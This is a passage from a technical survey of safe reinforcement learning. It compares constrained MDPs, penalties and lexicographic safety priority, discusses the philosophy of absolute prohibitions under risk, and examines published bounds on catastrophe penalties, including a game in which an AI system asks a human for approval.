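If the designer permits some risk but rules out randomising, there can be no penalty that makes the best permitted action even tie for the highest score. Add a third action that gives a reward of 0.05 and fails with probability 0.01. It is the best permitted action, since the only other one, the safe action, gives no reward. With a penalty of K, the third action scores 0.05 − 0.01K, which beats the safe action only if K is below 5 and beats the risky action only if K is above about 10.6. No penalty meets both conditions, so the agent never chooses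 the third action. *Vulcan* (2018), which presents a planning algorithm for problems with a cap on risk, includes a similar one-decision example and credits Undurti and How (2010) with showing that such problems exist.

Ramirez and colleagues give a version without probabilities. The task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. The solution is the point where sin x equals the limit, but minimising a weighted sum of the two puts x at one end of the range, whatever the fixed weight. In general, minimising a weighted sum can reach only trade-offs on the outer, convex edge of what is achievable. To find out whether a particular limit falls in a gap between these trade-offs, the designer would have to solve the constrained problem first.

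### Why strong duality does not help

A well-known theorem seems to contradict the example. If some policy stays strictly within the limit, a constrained MDP has a property called strong duality. To see what this means, write out the Lagrangian for the one-choice example, with a price of λ on risk:

L = x − λ(0.1x − 0.01) = x(1 − 0.1λ) + 0.01λ

The highest value of L that the agent can reach depends on the multiplier λ. When λ is below 10, the agent maximizes L by always gambling, which gives 1 − 0.09λ. When λ is above 10, it maximizes L by never gambling, which gives 0.01λ. This maximum is lowest at λ = 10, where both formulas give 0.1. Strong duality means that this lowest value equals the best return possible under the constraint, which is also 0.1 and is earned by gambling one time in ten.

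So the theorem holds, and it correctly gives 10 as the penalty, but with that penalty every value of x gives L = 0.1. Strong duality guarantees that the right policy maximises L, but not that it is the only policy that does. An agent that maximises L could just as well choose x = 1 and fail ten times as often as the designer permits, or choose x = 0 and earn no reward.

Massiani and colleagues explain why this happens whenever the right policy has to randomise. A single reward can make a mixture of two actions optimal only if it makes the actions equally good, and the agent then has no reason to prefer one mixture to another. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right multiplier turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*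 (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the same warning.

Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even whatever she does. But if she plays anything except an even mixture, Bob can change his strategy and start winning. In a constrained MDP, the penalty corresponds to Bob's strategy. The right policy is the one that leaves nothing to gain from changing the penalty, and an agent facing a fixed penalty has no way to find it. Algorithms that keep changing the penalty during training can avoid this problem, but they have other difficulties.

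### The dispute over the reward hypothesis

The goal in the one-choice example was to earn as much as possible while failing at most one time in a hundred. If no single reward expresses that goal, it looks like a counterexample to Sutton's reward hypothesis. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is limiting for any problem that starts with constraints of this kind.

In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues accept that an agent may have several objectives, but argue that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of them. They prefer a general method to separate methods for special cases. Vamplew and colleagues recall Sutton telling them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". They reply that having a single objective is the special case, and that a weighted combination can miss the best compromise.

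Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference ranking over possible histories and lotteries over histories. They prove that a reward can represent this ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. Any two options must be comparable (completeness), and the ranking must contain no cycles (transitivity). The other three axioms are independence, continuity and a condition on how delay affects preferences. Constrained goals can violate both independence and continuity.

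Independence means that if someone prefers A to B, mixing the same third option into both at the same odds doesn't reverse the preference. Bowling and colleagues construct a violation from four possible histories, and the one-choice example produces one too. In that example, let A be gambling one time in ten and B be always gambling. The designer prefers A because B breaks the limit. Suppose a lottery sends the agent to the safe action nine times in ten and otherwise lets it follow A or B. With A, the agent gambles one time in a hundred overall and earns 0.01. With B, it gambles one time in ten, which the limit permits, and earns 0.1, so the designer now prefers B.

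A defender of the reward hypothesis can say that such preferences are irrational, so the hypothesis doesn't have to cover them. A defender of constraints can say that the limit applies to the whole plan, and the lottery does reduce the plan's total risk. Neither view follows from the mathematics, but the objection has some merit, because when the lottery selects B, the agent takes a 10% risk of catastrophe that the designer would have refused if asked at that moment.

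In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2023) reach a similar result without appealing to rationality. They study Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, and define a task as a complete ranking of policies. They prove that a Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several signals only if a fixed weighted sum of those signals gives the same ranking. A constrained goal therefore has an equivalent Markov reward only if every policy meets the limit, no policy does, or both signals rank all policies alike. In the one-choice example, the designer ranks policies higher as x rises to 0.1 and much lower beyond that, while any Markov reward scores them along a straight line.

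Much depends on this definition of a task. Skalse and Abate point out that if the task is just to follow a particular deterministic policy, some Markov reward always makes that policy optimal. In the example with three actions, the designer could give a reward of 1 for the third action and 0 for the others. They think this standard is too weak, because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. The standard is also little help to a designer who doesn't already know which policy is best.

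*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) takes a position between the two sides. It considers goals that depend on how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. An ordinary reward adds up those frequencies with fixed weights. Constrained MDPs belong to a wider class, in which the goal can be any convex function of the frequencies. The paper proves that some goals in this class have no equivalent fixed reward because, as in the one-choice example, every fixed reward has an optimal policy without randomness, while some goals can only be optimised by a policy that randomises. A reward that changes during training is enough to solve these problems. One algorithm keeps revising the reward while another learns to maximise it, and the average of the resulting policies approaches a solution.

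A fixed reward can also be enough if the designer changes what the agent observes. Szepesvári claims only that no ordinary MDP with the same states and actions can replace a constrained one. Suppose the agent in the one-choice example sees a random digit before it acts, and the designer sets a penalty of 20 for a catastrophe unless the digit is 0. With any other digit, gambling has an expected reward of 1 − 2 = −1, so the agent gambles only when the digit is 0, one time in ten. This single reward produces exactly the right behaviour, but the designer had to work out the one-in-ten frequency before writing it. The reward hypothesis can therefore still hold in this example if the observations are allowed to change, but it no longer gives the designer a practical way to avoid solving the constrained problem.

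### Catastrophes within the limit

Any limit above zero permits some catastrophes, and the number depends on the period the limit covers. If a robot runs one mission a day and each mission carries a 1% risk of a fall, the robot has a 97% chance of falling within a year. To keep the risk for the whole year at 1%, the designer would have to limit the risk per mission to about 1 in 36,000.

The standard constraint also applies only to an average. Moghimi and Ávila Pires object that an agent can satisfy it by mixing rare catastrophes with needlessly cautious behaviour. They trained an agent in a simulated driving task with a budget for average cost. Its average stayed just below the budget, but single runs often exceeded it, sometimes by more than double. When they instead limited the cost in excess of the budget, the average overrun fell almost to zero and the agent lost only a little reward.

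That solution works for costs that build up over a run, but not for a catastrophe that can happen only once. The total cost of such a catastrophe is always 0 or 1, so any limit on the average of some function of that cost is equivalent to a limit on the probability of failure. The best policy in the one-choice example is a mixture of the kind Moghimi and Ávila Pires warn against, since it is perfectly cautious nine times in ten and reckless the tenth.

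An average can also hide differences between starting positions. Suppose a robot is equally likely to start in any of 100 rooms. A policy under which it always falls when it starts in one particular room, but never when it starts in the others, meets a 1% limit on the average probability of falling. The designer can prevent this by applying the limit to each starting position separately, as Massiani and colleagues do in their constrained problem.

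Szepesvári admits that in many applications randomisation is "just too hard to sell". If a self-driving car chooses its actions by chance, people will ask who is accountable and how anyone can explain what it did. Engineers can make the choices reproducible by recording the random numbers, but that doesn't answer either question. After an accident, a company would have to explain that its robot took a 10% risk of disaster because a particular number came up. A company with 1,000 robots could avoid randomising by assigning 100 of them to the risky route, and it should expect to lose ten. The average risk across all the robots is the same, but it falls entirely on those 100 and the people near them.

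Ruling out randomness also has drawbacks. In the one-choice example with two actions, it reduces the best permitted return from 0.1 to zero. Szepesvári notes that the loss can be as large as the difference between the best policy and the worst. With several constraints, it is NP-hard even to tell whether any policy without randomness satisfies them, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large problem.

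Finally, the designer still has to choose the limit, and every choice implies a tradeoff between reward and catastrophes. With a limit between 0 and 0.1, the designer in the one-choice example gives up 10 units of reward for each catastrophe avoided. If the risky action's reward were 5 instead of 1, the same limit would mean giving up 50 units per catastrophe avoided. A fixed limit therefore implies very different values for the same harm in different tasks.

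Setting a separate limit for each robot can be wasteful. Suppose one robot's risky action gives a reward of 1 and another's gives 5, each action fails with probability 0.1, and each robot is limited to 0.01 expected catastrophes. Each can then take its risky action one time in ten, for a combined average reward of 0.6 and 0.02 expected catastrophes. If only the second robot took its risky action, two times in ten, the expected number of catastrophes would be the same but the average reward would rise to 1.0. A joint limit would allow this, but only if the designer can compare the two robots' rewards.

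Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold, and constraints for requirements that nobody may trade away. Sometimes a regulator or customer sets the constraint's threshold, and the designer only has to meet it. A designer who has to choose the threshold makes the same judgement about reward and harm that a penalty requires, but leaves the exchange rate between them implicit.

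## The case for giving safety absolute priority

A penalty and a limit on risk both imply some rate at which reward makes up for catastrophe. Supporters of absolute priority deny that any such rate exists. They would choose the safest policy and use reward only to break ties between equally safe ones. Philosophers call this lexical priority because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

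### A concert and a mountain

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) compares a finite penalty for disaster with an infinite one. It covers planning, where a program already has a model of the world and works out a policy before it acts. The agent has to reach a goal as efficiently as possible, and some states are dead ends, from which it can never reach the goal.

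In the first example, a traveller with an expensive concert ticket remembers on the day of the concert that it is in another city. A business jet costs a great deal but will almost certainly arrive on time. A regular airline is much cheaper, but the traveller may miss a connection. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so a rational traveller takes the airline.

In a second example, a group of climbers plans an ascent of Mount Everest. Every route carries some risk of death, and the climbers may regard death as infinitely bad. As with a penalty that grows without bound, every policy then gets the same score, so the scores don't distinguish a route with a 1% risk of death from one with a 50% risk. Ordinary losses also have no effect on the scores, because adding a finite number to infinity changes nothing.

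Kolobov and colleagues therefore drop the infinite penalty and compare policies on two criteria, in order of priority. They first prefer the policy with the higher probability of reaching the goal. If two policies have the same probability, they prefer the one with the lower expected cost on the runs that reach the goal.

Kolobov and colleagues' model strictly puts success, not safety, first, because it defines a dead end as any state from which the goal can't be reached. If the goal is a summit, a climber who turns back alive and can't try again counts the same as one who dies. If the goal were instead to be alive at the end of the month, the best plan would be to stay at home. Any agent that puts safety first has this problem when doing nothing is an option. The model avoids it because doing nothing also counts as failure.

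### The two-stage method

The program first ignores costs and finds P*(s), the highest probability of reaching the goal from each state s. The goal itself has a P* of 1, and every other state satisfies

P*(s) = max over actions a of Σ T(s, a, s′) · P*(s′)

where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states. Loops cause trouble here. Suppose a climber at base camp can climb, with a 60% chance of success, or wait. Waiting leads back to camp, so a wrong guess that the camp has a P* of 1 satisfies the equation too. The program has to detect such loops and correct the guess.

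In the second stage, the program deletes the dead ends and every action that lowers the probability of success. It then adjusts the remaining probabilities so that they describe only successful runs:

T′(s, a, s′) = T(s, a, s′) · P*(s′) / P*(s)

Suppose climbing from camp leads to a ridge or a glacier with equal probability, and the chance of success is 0.9 from the ridge and 0.3 from the glacier. The camp's P* is then 0.6. Of the climbs that succeed, 75% (0.5 × 0.9/0.6) go by the ridge, so costs on the ridge count three times as much as costs on the glacier. The altered problem has no dead ends, so standard methods can find its lowest-cost policy.

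### When a finite penalty does the same job

Kolobov and colleagues also prove that the two-stage method is never strictly necessary. For every problem of this kind, there is some finite penalty D for reaching a dead end above which the optimal policies are exactly those that the two-stage method would choose. A problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest gap between the safest policies and the rest in the probability of reaching a dead end. With a large enough D, even that gap outweighs any other advantage of a less safe policy.

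The proof doesn't give the size of D, and if D is too small, a planner can return a policy that risks a dead end even when a safe one exists. In the paper's example, a safe action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while a risky one costs 1 and leads to a dead end half the time. With D = 4, the risky action has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, the same as the safe one, so a planner could choose either.

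They then tested both methods on 21 benchmark problems from planning competitions, most of which had dead ends that no policy could be sure of avoiding. After inspecting the problems, they guessed a penalty of 500, and on every problem it produced a policy that was also optimal under absolute priority. The penalty method was at least ten times faster. The gap was widest on problems where the agent could be sure of success, because the two-stage program had to search every reachable state to confirm that nothing could go wrong.

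Increasing the penalty to 500 million changed the running time by a factor of at most 1.5. The effect was this small only because separate routines recognised most dead ends immediately. Without them, the program had to raise its estimate of a dead end's cost little by little, and it took orders of magnitude longer. The experiments therefore support large penalties for planners that know how their environment works and can recognise its dead ends, but most learning agents can't do both.

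The penalty model also has an oddity. Suppose a state offers only one action, which reaches the goal with a small probability ε, otherwise leads to a dead end, and costs ε(D + 1). The expected cost of being in that state is

ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε

A state with some chance of success is therefore slightly worse than certain failure, which costs D. Kolobov and colleagues remark that a larger D doesn't help, but that is only because the action's cost in their example grows with D. If the action has a fixed cost c, the state becomes better than certain failure once D exceeds c/ε. With c = 1 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, D must exceed 1,000. Kolobov and colleagues instead let the agent give up and incur the penalty D whenever its expected cost would reach D. In the concert example, the agent stays at home and writes off the ticket.

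The equivalence covers only the best policies, which agents rarely find. Skalse and Abate's result about rankings applies to absolute priority too, so except in degenerate cases, no single reward also ranks the worse policies correctly. Suppose the two-action example also had a third action that is completely safe but has a reward of −10. Absolute priority ranks always taking this action above a policy that takes the risky action one time in a thousand and otherwise takes the action with a reward of −3, because the second policy sometimes fails. A penalty gives the same ranking only if D is above about 14,000. If the agent takes the risky action one time in a million, D has to be above about 14 million, and the required D grows without limit as the risky action gets rarer.

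### The continuity axiom

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, derives the use of a single number for each outcome from a few axioms. Absolute priority violates one of these axioms, continuity. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, continuity requires that some gamble between A and C, with a small enough chance of C, is at least as good as B.

Let A be the delivery robot's fast route with no fall, worth 100. Let B be the slow route, worth 50, and let C be a fall. Suppose a fall is worth −1,000,000. A gamble that gives C with probability p and A otherwise is worth

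100(1 − p) − 1,000,000p

which equals 50 when p is about one in 20,000. Below that, the gamble is better than the slow route. Making a fall a million times worse moves the break-even point to about one in 20 billion, but no finite number removes it. Someone who gives safety absolute priority takes the slow route at every p above zero. No assignment of ordinary numbers to A, B and C can represent that preference.

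Pairs of numbers can give avoiding death absolute priority while still ranking different risks of death. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith (2025) gives a death the utility (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1), averages each position separately, and compares the second position only when the first is tied. Suppose a doctor must choose between three drugs that would each cure a fatal disease but carry a 20%, 1% and one-in-100-million risk of a fatal reaction. If death has infinite disutility, all three drugs tie. With pairs, they score (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), so the doctor must give the third.

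Ranking gambles by pairs also satisfies the independence axiom, which constrained goals can violate. Mixing the same third option into two gambles at the same odds shrinks the difference between them in each position of the pair but doesn't change its sign, so the ranking stays the same. A defender of absolute priority therefore gives up less of the standard theory than someone who sets a limit of one fall in a hundred.

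Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, object that ordered criteria like the one from Kolobov and colleagues never trade probability against cost. They build on Freire and Delgado's 2017 criterion, which scores a run by a utility that falls as cost rises but stays within a fixed range, plus a bonus for reaching the goal. If the bonus is larger than the range, every successful run scores higher than every failed one, whatever their costs. But the agent maximises the average score, so it can still accept a slightly lower chance of success in exchange for a lower cost.

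The size of the bonus limits how much chance of success the agent will give up to reduce cost. If the bonus is 99 times the range, the agent will never choose a policy with less than 99% of the best available chance of success. When the safest policy succeeds 90% of the time, any rival has to succeed more than 89.1% of the time. The agent therefore prefers any success to any failure but may still accept a slightly higher risk of failure to reduce cost, and its preferences satisfy continuity. However, the best action depends on the cost already accumulated, so the policy can need a great deal of memory. With the exponential utility that Freire and colleagues use, further costs matter less as the total grows. Beyond a certain total, the agent maximises its chance of success and uses cost only to break ties.

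### Learning to put safety first

A planner can compute exact probabilities, but a learning agent has only estimates, and two estimates almost never tie. So a learning agent that used reward only to break exact ties would rarely use it.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues solve this with a tolerance in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their agent learns separate values for safety and reward. In every state, it keeps the actions whose safety value is within the tolerance of the highest, then picks the one with the highest reward value. Measuring from the safest action prevents cyclic preferences. If the agent instead compared actions in pairs and treated close risks as equal, it could prefer B to A and C to B for their reward, and then A to C for its safety.

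This method provably finds a truly lexicographic policy if the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference between any two action values, but a designer can't know that difference in advance. For an arbitrary tolerance τ, the guarantee is weaker: the final policy's safety value falls short of the best possible by at most τ/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.001, this bound is 0.1. If the safety signal is the discounted risk of a fall, concessions of a tenth of a percentage point per decision can add up to ten percentage points.

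Their second family of methods adjusts the policy directly. The agent first improves safety until safety stops increasing, then improves reward while Lagrange multipliers hold safety close to the level reached. This amounts to a constrained MDP in which the agent finds the threshold itself. Skalse and colleagues consider this the main practical advantage, since a designer may want a policy that is as safe as possible without knowing how safe that is. A fixed threshold would be either impossible to meet or looser than necessary.

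None of this protects the agent while it learns. The proof for the first method requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, including the fatal ones, which is possible only in a simulator.

Skalse and colleagues ran their lexicographic algorithms and three constrained ones ten times each on three simulated tasks. In the first, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart without leaving a safe zone. Most of the algorithms learned to be fairly safe, and a lexicographic one earned the most reward among those. The second task was a grid with unsafe squares, where a random push moved the agent on one step in ten. The safest algorithm was lexicographic, but it earned no reward. Two other lexicographic algorithms earned the most reward and were about as safe as two of the constrained ones. In the third task, driving through a busy intersection, every algorithm caused about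 as many collisions as an agent acting at random, but still learned to collect more reward. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, though a designer who cared about collisions above all might prefer the car to stop.

Wray and colleagues relaxed the ordering further, according to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), by letting the order of priorities change from state to state and allowing a specified loss in a higher objective to improve a lower one. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) point out that the usual equation for computing values step by step doesn't apply to lexicographic tasks with thresholds, and that earlier methods sometimes never reached the goal. They propose adjusting the policy only in directions that improve one objective without harming the more important ones.

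A method can also be called lexicographic without giving safety absolute priority. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on recorded data, for settings such as driving where trial and error is too dangerous. Its algorithm alternates between reducing cost and increasing reward, an order the paper describes as safety first, then performance. But the second step accepts any policy whose expected cost is within a fixed budget, enforced by a Lagrange multiplier. Between two policies within the budget, the agent prefers the one with more reward, even if the other is safer. Reducing cost first may well help training, and the paper reports fewer violations than constrained methods, but the goal is still that of an ordinary constrained MDP. A version with several costs, which can put avoiding collisions before obeying traffic rules, comes closer to a lexicographic ordering.

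### Absolute prohibitions under risk

Moral philosophers have debated absolute priority for longer than reinforcement learning researchers have, because some ethical theories forbid certain acts whatever the benefit. Kant held that one must always keep a promise, and Elizabeth Anscombe that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) examines what such theories imply when nobody knows whether an act is of the forbidden kind. In its example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. The rescuer can't tell whether the skier means to kill them, in which case shooting may be permissible, or is innocent.

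In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) extends the problem to every theory that ranks one kind of reason absolutely above another. Such a theory can treat an act that has some probability of being forbidden in one of three ways.

An absolute prohibition can rule out any act that has a nonzero chance of violating it. This corresponds to giving safety absolute priority in an agent. Huemer thinks this view is absurdly demanding, because almost any act has some chance of breaking a forgotten promise. A robot that followed it would give up a lifetime of deliveries to lower its risk of falling from two in a trillion to one in a trillion.

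It can forbid the act only when p is exactly 1. Almost nothing is certain, so the prohibition would almost never apply.

A rule that gives safety absolute priority can instead set a threshold for acceptable risk, like the limit in a constrained MDP, but this leads to inconsistent verdicts. Suppose the threshold is 1% and a robot has two valuable errands, each with an independent 0.9% risk of a fall. Each errand is permissible whether or not the robot runs the other, but running both carries a risk of about 1.8%, which is forbidden. This violates a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". The tolerance that Skalse and colleagues use has the same weakness, since an agent can make an acceptable concession at every step and end up with an unacceptable total.

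Defenders of absolute priority can apply the risk threshold to a whole series of acts. Huemer objects that this rule would forbid any criminal justice system in a large society. Suppose the chance of imprisoning an innocent person must stay below 1% across all trials, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below one in 100,000. After a million convictions near that limit, at least one innocent person has almost certainly gone to prison. It is also unclear whose acts belong in the series. If each juror counts only their own past verdicts, a juror who once accepted a 4% chance of innocence needs stronger evidence next time than a juror who never did.

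This reply works better for machines than for people. A designer can state in advance which robots and which period a limit covers, and an undiscounted constraint on a whole run already limits the total risk. The choice of period is still arbitrary, but it no longer produces contradictory instructions for two errands in the same run.

A second reply is to limit the risk to each individual rather than the risk that someone will suffer. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a just war either by shooting one person who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, with a million civilians inside. If the limit is 10% per person, the soldier may not shoot the one person but may destroy the city, because each city has only a 10% chance of being picked. A designer who limits the risk from each robot to each bystander should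 expect the same kind of result, because choosing victims at random from a larger group can keep each person's risk within the limit.

Others ignore very small risks. Lee-Stronach proposes this in *Moral priorities under risk* (2020), and Martin Smith develops it. Most people would drive to a pharmacy to cure a friend's headache, even if the drive had a one-in-10-million chance of killing someone. If everyone may ignore risks below one in 5 million, they may make the drive even when lives have absolute priority.

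Smith shows that the answer then depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Suppose 10 pills in a pile of 10 million contain poison. The chance of handing over a poisoned pill is one in a million, too large to ignore. But if each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a chance of only one in 10 million, and all ten are ignored. A learning agent has the same problem when time is divided into steps. If it ignores risks below one in a million per step, it can take ten million steps, each with a risk just under that level, and will almost certainly fall. A designer can also bring any risk under the level by making the steps shorter. Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that would be sufficiently abnormal, rather than sufficiently improbable. That may suit moral judgement, but test runs give a designer frequencies, and it is not obvious how to get a measure of abnormality from them.

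Huemer prefers to give up absolute priority. If a violation that is certain to happen has a finite weight W, a violation with probability p has weight p × W, and the inconsistencies disappear. This is a penalty, with W in place of K. An absolutist can object that it assumes an exchange rate between violations and benefits, which is the point in dispute. The dispute matters less to a designer than it may seem, because with a W of a million and 50 units of reward at stake, the two views differ only when the difference in risk is smaller than one in 20,000. Showing that even one policy's risk is below that level takes about 60,000 test runs without a failure. An agent that let smaller differences override every benefit would usually be acting on errors in its risk estimates.

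## How large the penalty must be when outcomes are uncertain

When every action has one certain outcome, the formula from Thomas and colleagues gives a sufficient penalty based on the range of rewards, the discount factor and the longest delay before a failure. When outcomes are uncertain, the penalty also depends on the probability that a risky action leads to a catastrophe. The smaller this probability, the larger the penalty has to be.

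### Solving the robot example

On the fast route, the delivery robot earns 1 per step and falls with probability q. Let V be the value of always taking that route when a fall costs K. After each step without a fall, the robot faces the same future again, discounted by 0.99, so

V = 1 − qK + 0.99(1 − q)V

V = (1 − qK) / (0.01 + 0.99q)

The slow route is worth 50, so it is the better choice whenever V is below 50. Solving for K gives

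K > 0.5/q − 49.5

| Chance of a fall per step, q | Penalty needed | Average steps before a fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 450 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,950 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 500,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a billion | 500 million | 1 billion |

(If the charge falls due one step after the fall, the condition becomes K > 0.5/(0.99q) − 50, which gives about 455 for q = 0.001 and about 5,000 for q = 0.0001.)

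When q is above about 1%, the robot needs no penalty, because the deliveries it would lose are enough to keep it off the fast route. Below that, the required penalty grows without limit as q falls, roughly as 1/q. At q = 0, no penalty is needed, because the fast route is harmless and the robot should take it.

No fixed penalty therefore excludes every small risk. A robot that is penalized K for falling takes the fast route whenever q, the probability of falling per step, is below 0.5/(K + 49.5). With a penalty of a million, that threshold is about one in two million. If q is one in ten million, the fast route is still worth about 90 after subtracting the expected penalty, so the robot keeps taking it and eventually falls with probability 1.

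The same calculation works for any two policies. For the safer one to win, K must exceed

(extra return from the riskier policy) / (extra discounted risk of the riskier policy)

At q = 0.001, the fast route earns 41 more than the slow one before any penalty and has a discounted risk of 0.091, a ratio of about 450. To guarantee the safest policy, K must exceed the largest such ratio among all riskier policies. A designer who can't calculate that ratio can use an upper bound for the numerator and a lower bound for the denominator. Two published bounds on K use this method.

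### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues study tasks without discounting that end when the agent reaches a final state, which may be unsafe. Their bound, the Minmax penalty, depends on two properties of the environment. The diameter is the largest average number of steps to a final state, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish. The controllability measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. For any two policies, there is a state from which their probabilities of ending safely differ most, and the controllability is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies.

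With ordinary rewards between R_min and R_max, the reward for entering an unsafe state must be below

(R_min − R_max) × diameter / controllability

or below R_min, if that is lower. The diameter limits how much reward the agent could gain by taking a risk, and the controllability limits how small the extra risk could be.

If the discount factor is treated as a 1% chance per step that the robot's mission ends safely, the diameter is 100 steps. At q = 0.001, the robot's chance of falling before the mission ends is 0 on the slow route and 0.091 on the fast one, so the controllability is 0.091. With rewards between 0 and 1, the Minmax penalty is about 1,100, more than twice the 450 needed. The difference is mainly because the formula allows for a gain of 1 per step from taking risks, whereas the fast route gains only 0.5.

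As written, the definition makes controllability zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, as when a building has two harmless corridors, so the minimum should cover only pairs of policies that differ in safety. The range of rewards must also include zero. If every move gives a reward of −1 and the designer sets both R_min and R_max to −1, the formula gives a penalty no larger than the −1 for an ordinary move, however long the safe path is.

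Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate the formula with a version of their four-state chain in which moves have random outcomes. The agent starts next to an unsafe state, and the goal lies beyond a middle state. The careful action leads to the middle state with probability 1 − p and to the unsafe state with probability p. The reckless action reverses these probabilities. From the middle state, each move reaches the goal with probability 1 − p and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Every move gives a reward of −1, except a move into the unsafe state, which incurs the penalty instead.

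Going through the middle state costs 1 + 1/(1 − p) on average, and the agent prefers to avoid the unsafe state exactly when the penalty is larger than that. The Minmax penalty is often much larger:

| p | Controllability | Minmax penalty | Penalty actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 10 | 2.67 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 100 | 2.96 |

The 2023 text of *ROSARL* presents the Minmax penalty as an exact threshold. Under its theorem, any larger penalty makes the optimal policy safe, and any smaller one makes it unsafe whatever the task rewards are. The table contradicts the second claim, and so does one of the paper's observations. When p was close to 0.5, a penalty of 1/controllability, half the Minmax penalty, still produced safe policies.

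An even simpler example has one decision and rewards between −1 and 0. The agent can take a safe exit with reward 0 or an unsafe exit with reward −0.5. Diameter and controllability are both 1, so the formula gives −1 for the unsafe exit, although −0.5 is already enough to make the agent prefer the safe one. If the safe exit's reward were −1 instead, the agent would prefer any unsafe exit with a reward above −1, and the formula would be exactly right.

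The Minmax penalty is therefore large enough for even the worst reward function in the given range, but it can be larger than that function requires. In the chain with p = 0.49, the least favourable case for safety is a reward of −1 for moving to the middle state after the careful action and 0 after the reckless one. This case requires a penalty of about 27, rather than 100. As p approaches 0.5, this requirement also grows without limit, which is why the formula has to divide by controllability.

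An agent can't easily measure either property, since both depend on every policy it might follow. Nangue Tasse and colleagues instead have the agent track the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state, and use the difference as the penalty, without dividing by controllability. They expect the penalty to rise by itself in a random environment, because each accident lowers the agent's estimates.

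In the robot example, the penalty wouldn't rise far enough. The working state's value is at most 100, and it stays well above zero even when the penalty for a fall is 100. With accurate estimates, the penalty would therefore settle at about 100, and the robot would keep taking the fast route at q = 0.001. Errors during learning could push the penalty higher, but a designer can't rely on them.

### A minimum probability of failure

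*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) derives a similar bound for an AI system that a human can oversee. At each step the system chooses to act alone ("play") or ask for approval ("ask"), while the human chooses to trust or oversee. The human can correct an action only if the system asks and the human oversees. Asking and overseeing carry small penalties, c_ask and c_over, and each unsafe action carries a penalty λ.

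They assume that every policy that is not perfectly safe commits a violation with probability at least η. They then prove that the best joint policy is perfectly safe if

λ > (c_ask + c_over) / ((1 − γ)η)

The proof compares the returns of safe and unsafe policies. At worst, a safe policy loses c_ask for asking and c_over for overseeing at every step, so its return is at least −(c_ask + c_over)/(1 − γ). According to the proof, an unsafe policy's return is at most −λη. When λ exceeds the bound, even the worst safe policy has a higher return than every unsafe one.

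In one of the paper's experiments, on a grid with patches of lava, both costs are 0.1, the penalty is 50 and the discount factor is 0.99. The formula covers that penalty only if every unsafe policy fails at least 40% of the time. The trained pair reached zero violations, but the theorem explains this result only if that condition holds.

The condition is hard to meet because the policies may choose actions at random. Suppose the system faces one dangerous decision, where playing always causes a violation and asking never does. A policy that plays with probability x then causes a violation with probability x. Since x can be arbitrarily small, there is no η above zero for which every unsafe policy causes a violation with probability at least η.

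The designer can fix this by applying the assumption only to deterministic policies. In a finite problem, the lowest probability of failure among unsafe deterministic policies is above zero, for the same reason as in Kolobov, Mausam and Weld's proof about absolute priority. The fix also covers random policies that achieve the highest return, because they mix only optimal actions.

The proof has a second gap, which this repair doesn't close. A violation at step t lowers the discounted return by λγᵗ, not λ, so an unsafe policy that usually fails late can have a return well above −λη. In the robot example, suppose that asking and overseeing together put the robot on the slow route, which reduces its reward by 0.5 per step, that playing puts it on the fast route with no reduction, and that a fall ends the game. Any fixed policy that sometimes takes the fast route, even at random, eventually falls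 with probability 1, so η is 1 and the formula gives a penalty of 50. When q is one in 10,000, the penalty actually has to be about 5,050.

The designer can correct the bound by defining η as the smallest discounted risk of any unsafe policy. In this example, η is about 0.0099, the discounted risk of the policy that always plays, and dividing 50 by 0.0099 gives the correct bound. Alternatively, if every unsafe policy has at least an η chance of failing within T steps, the designer can divide the original bound by γ^T, as in the bounds for deterministic systems.

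### Why no reward works in every environment

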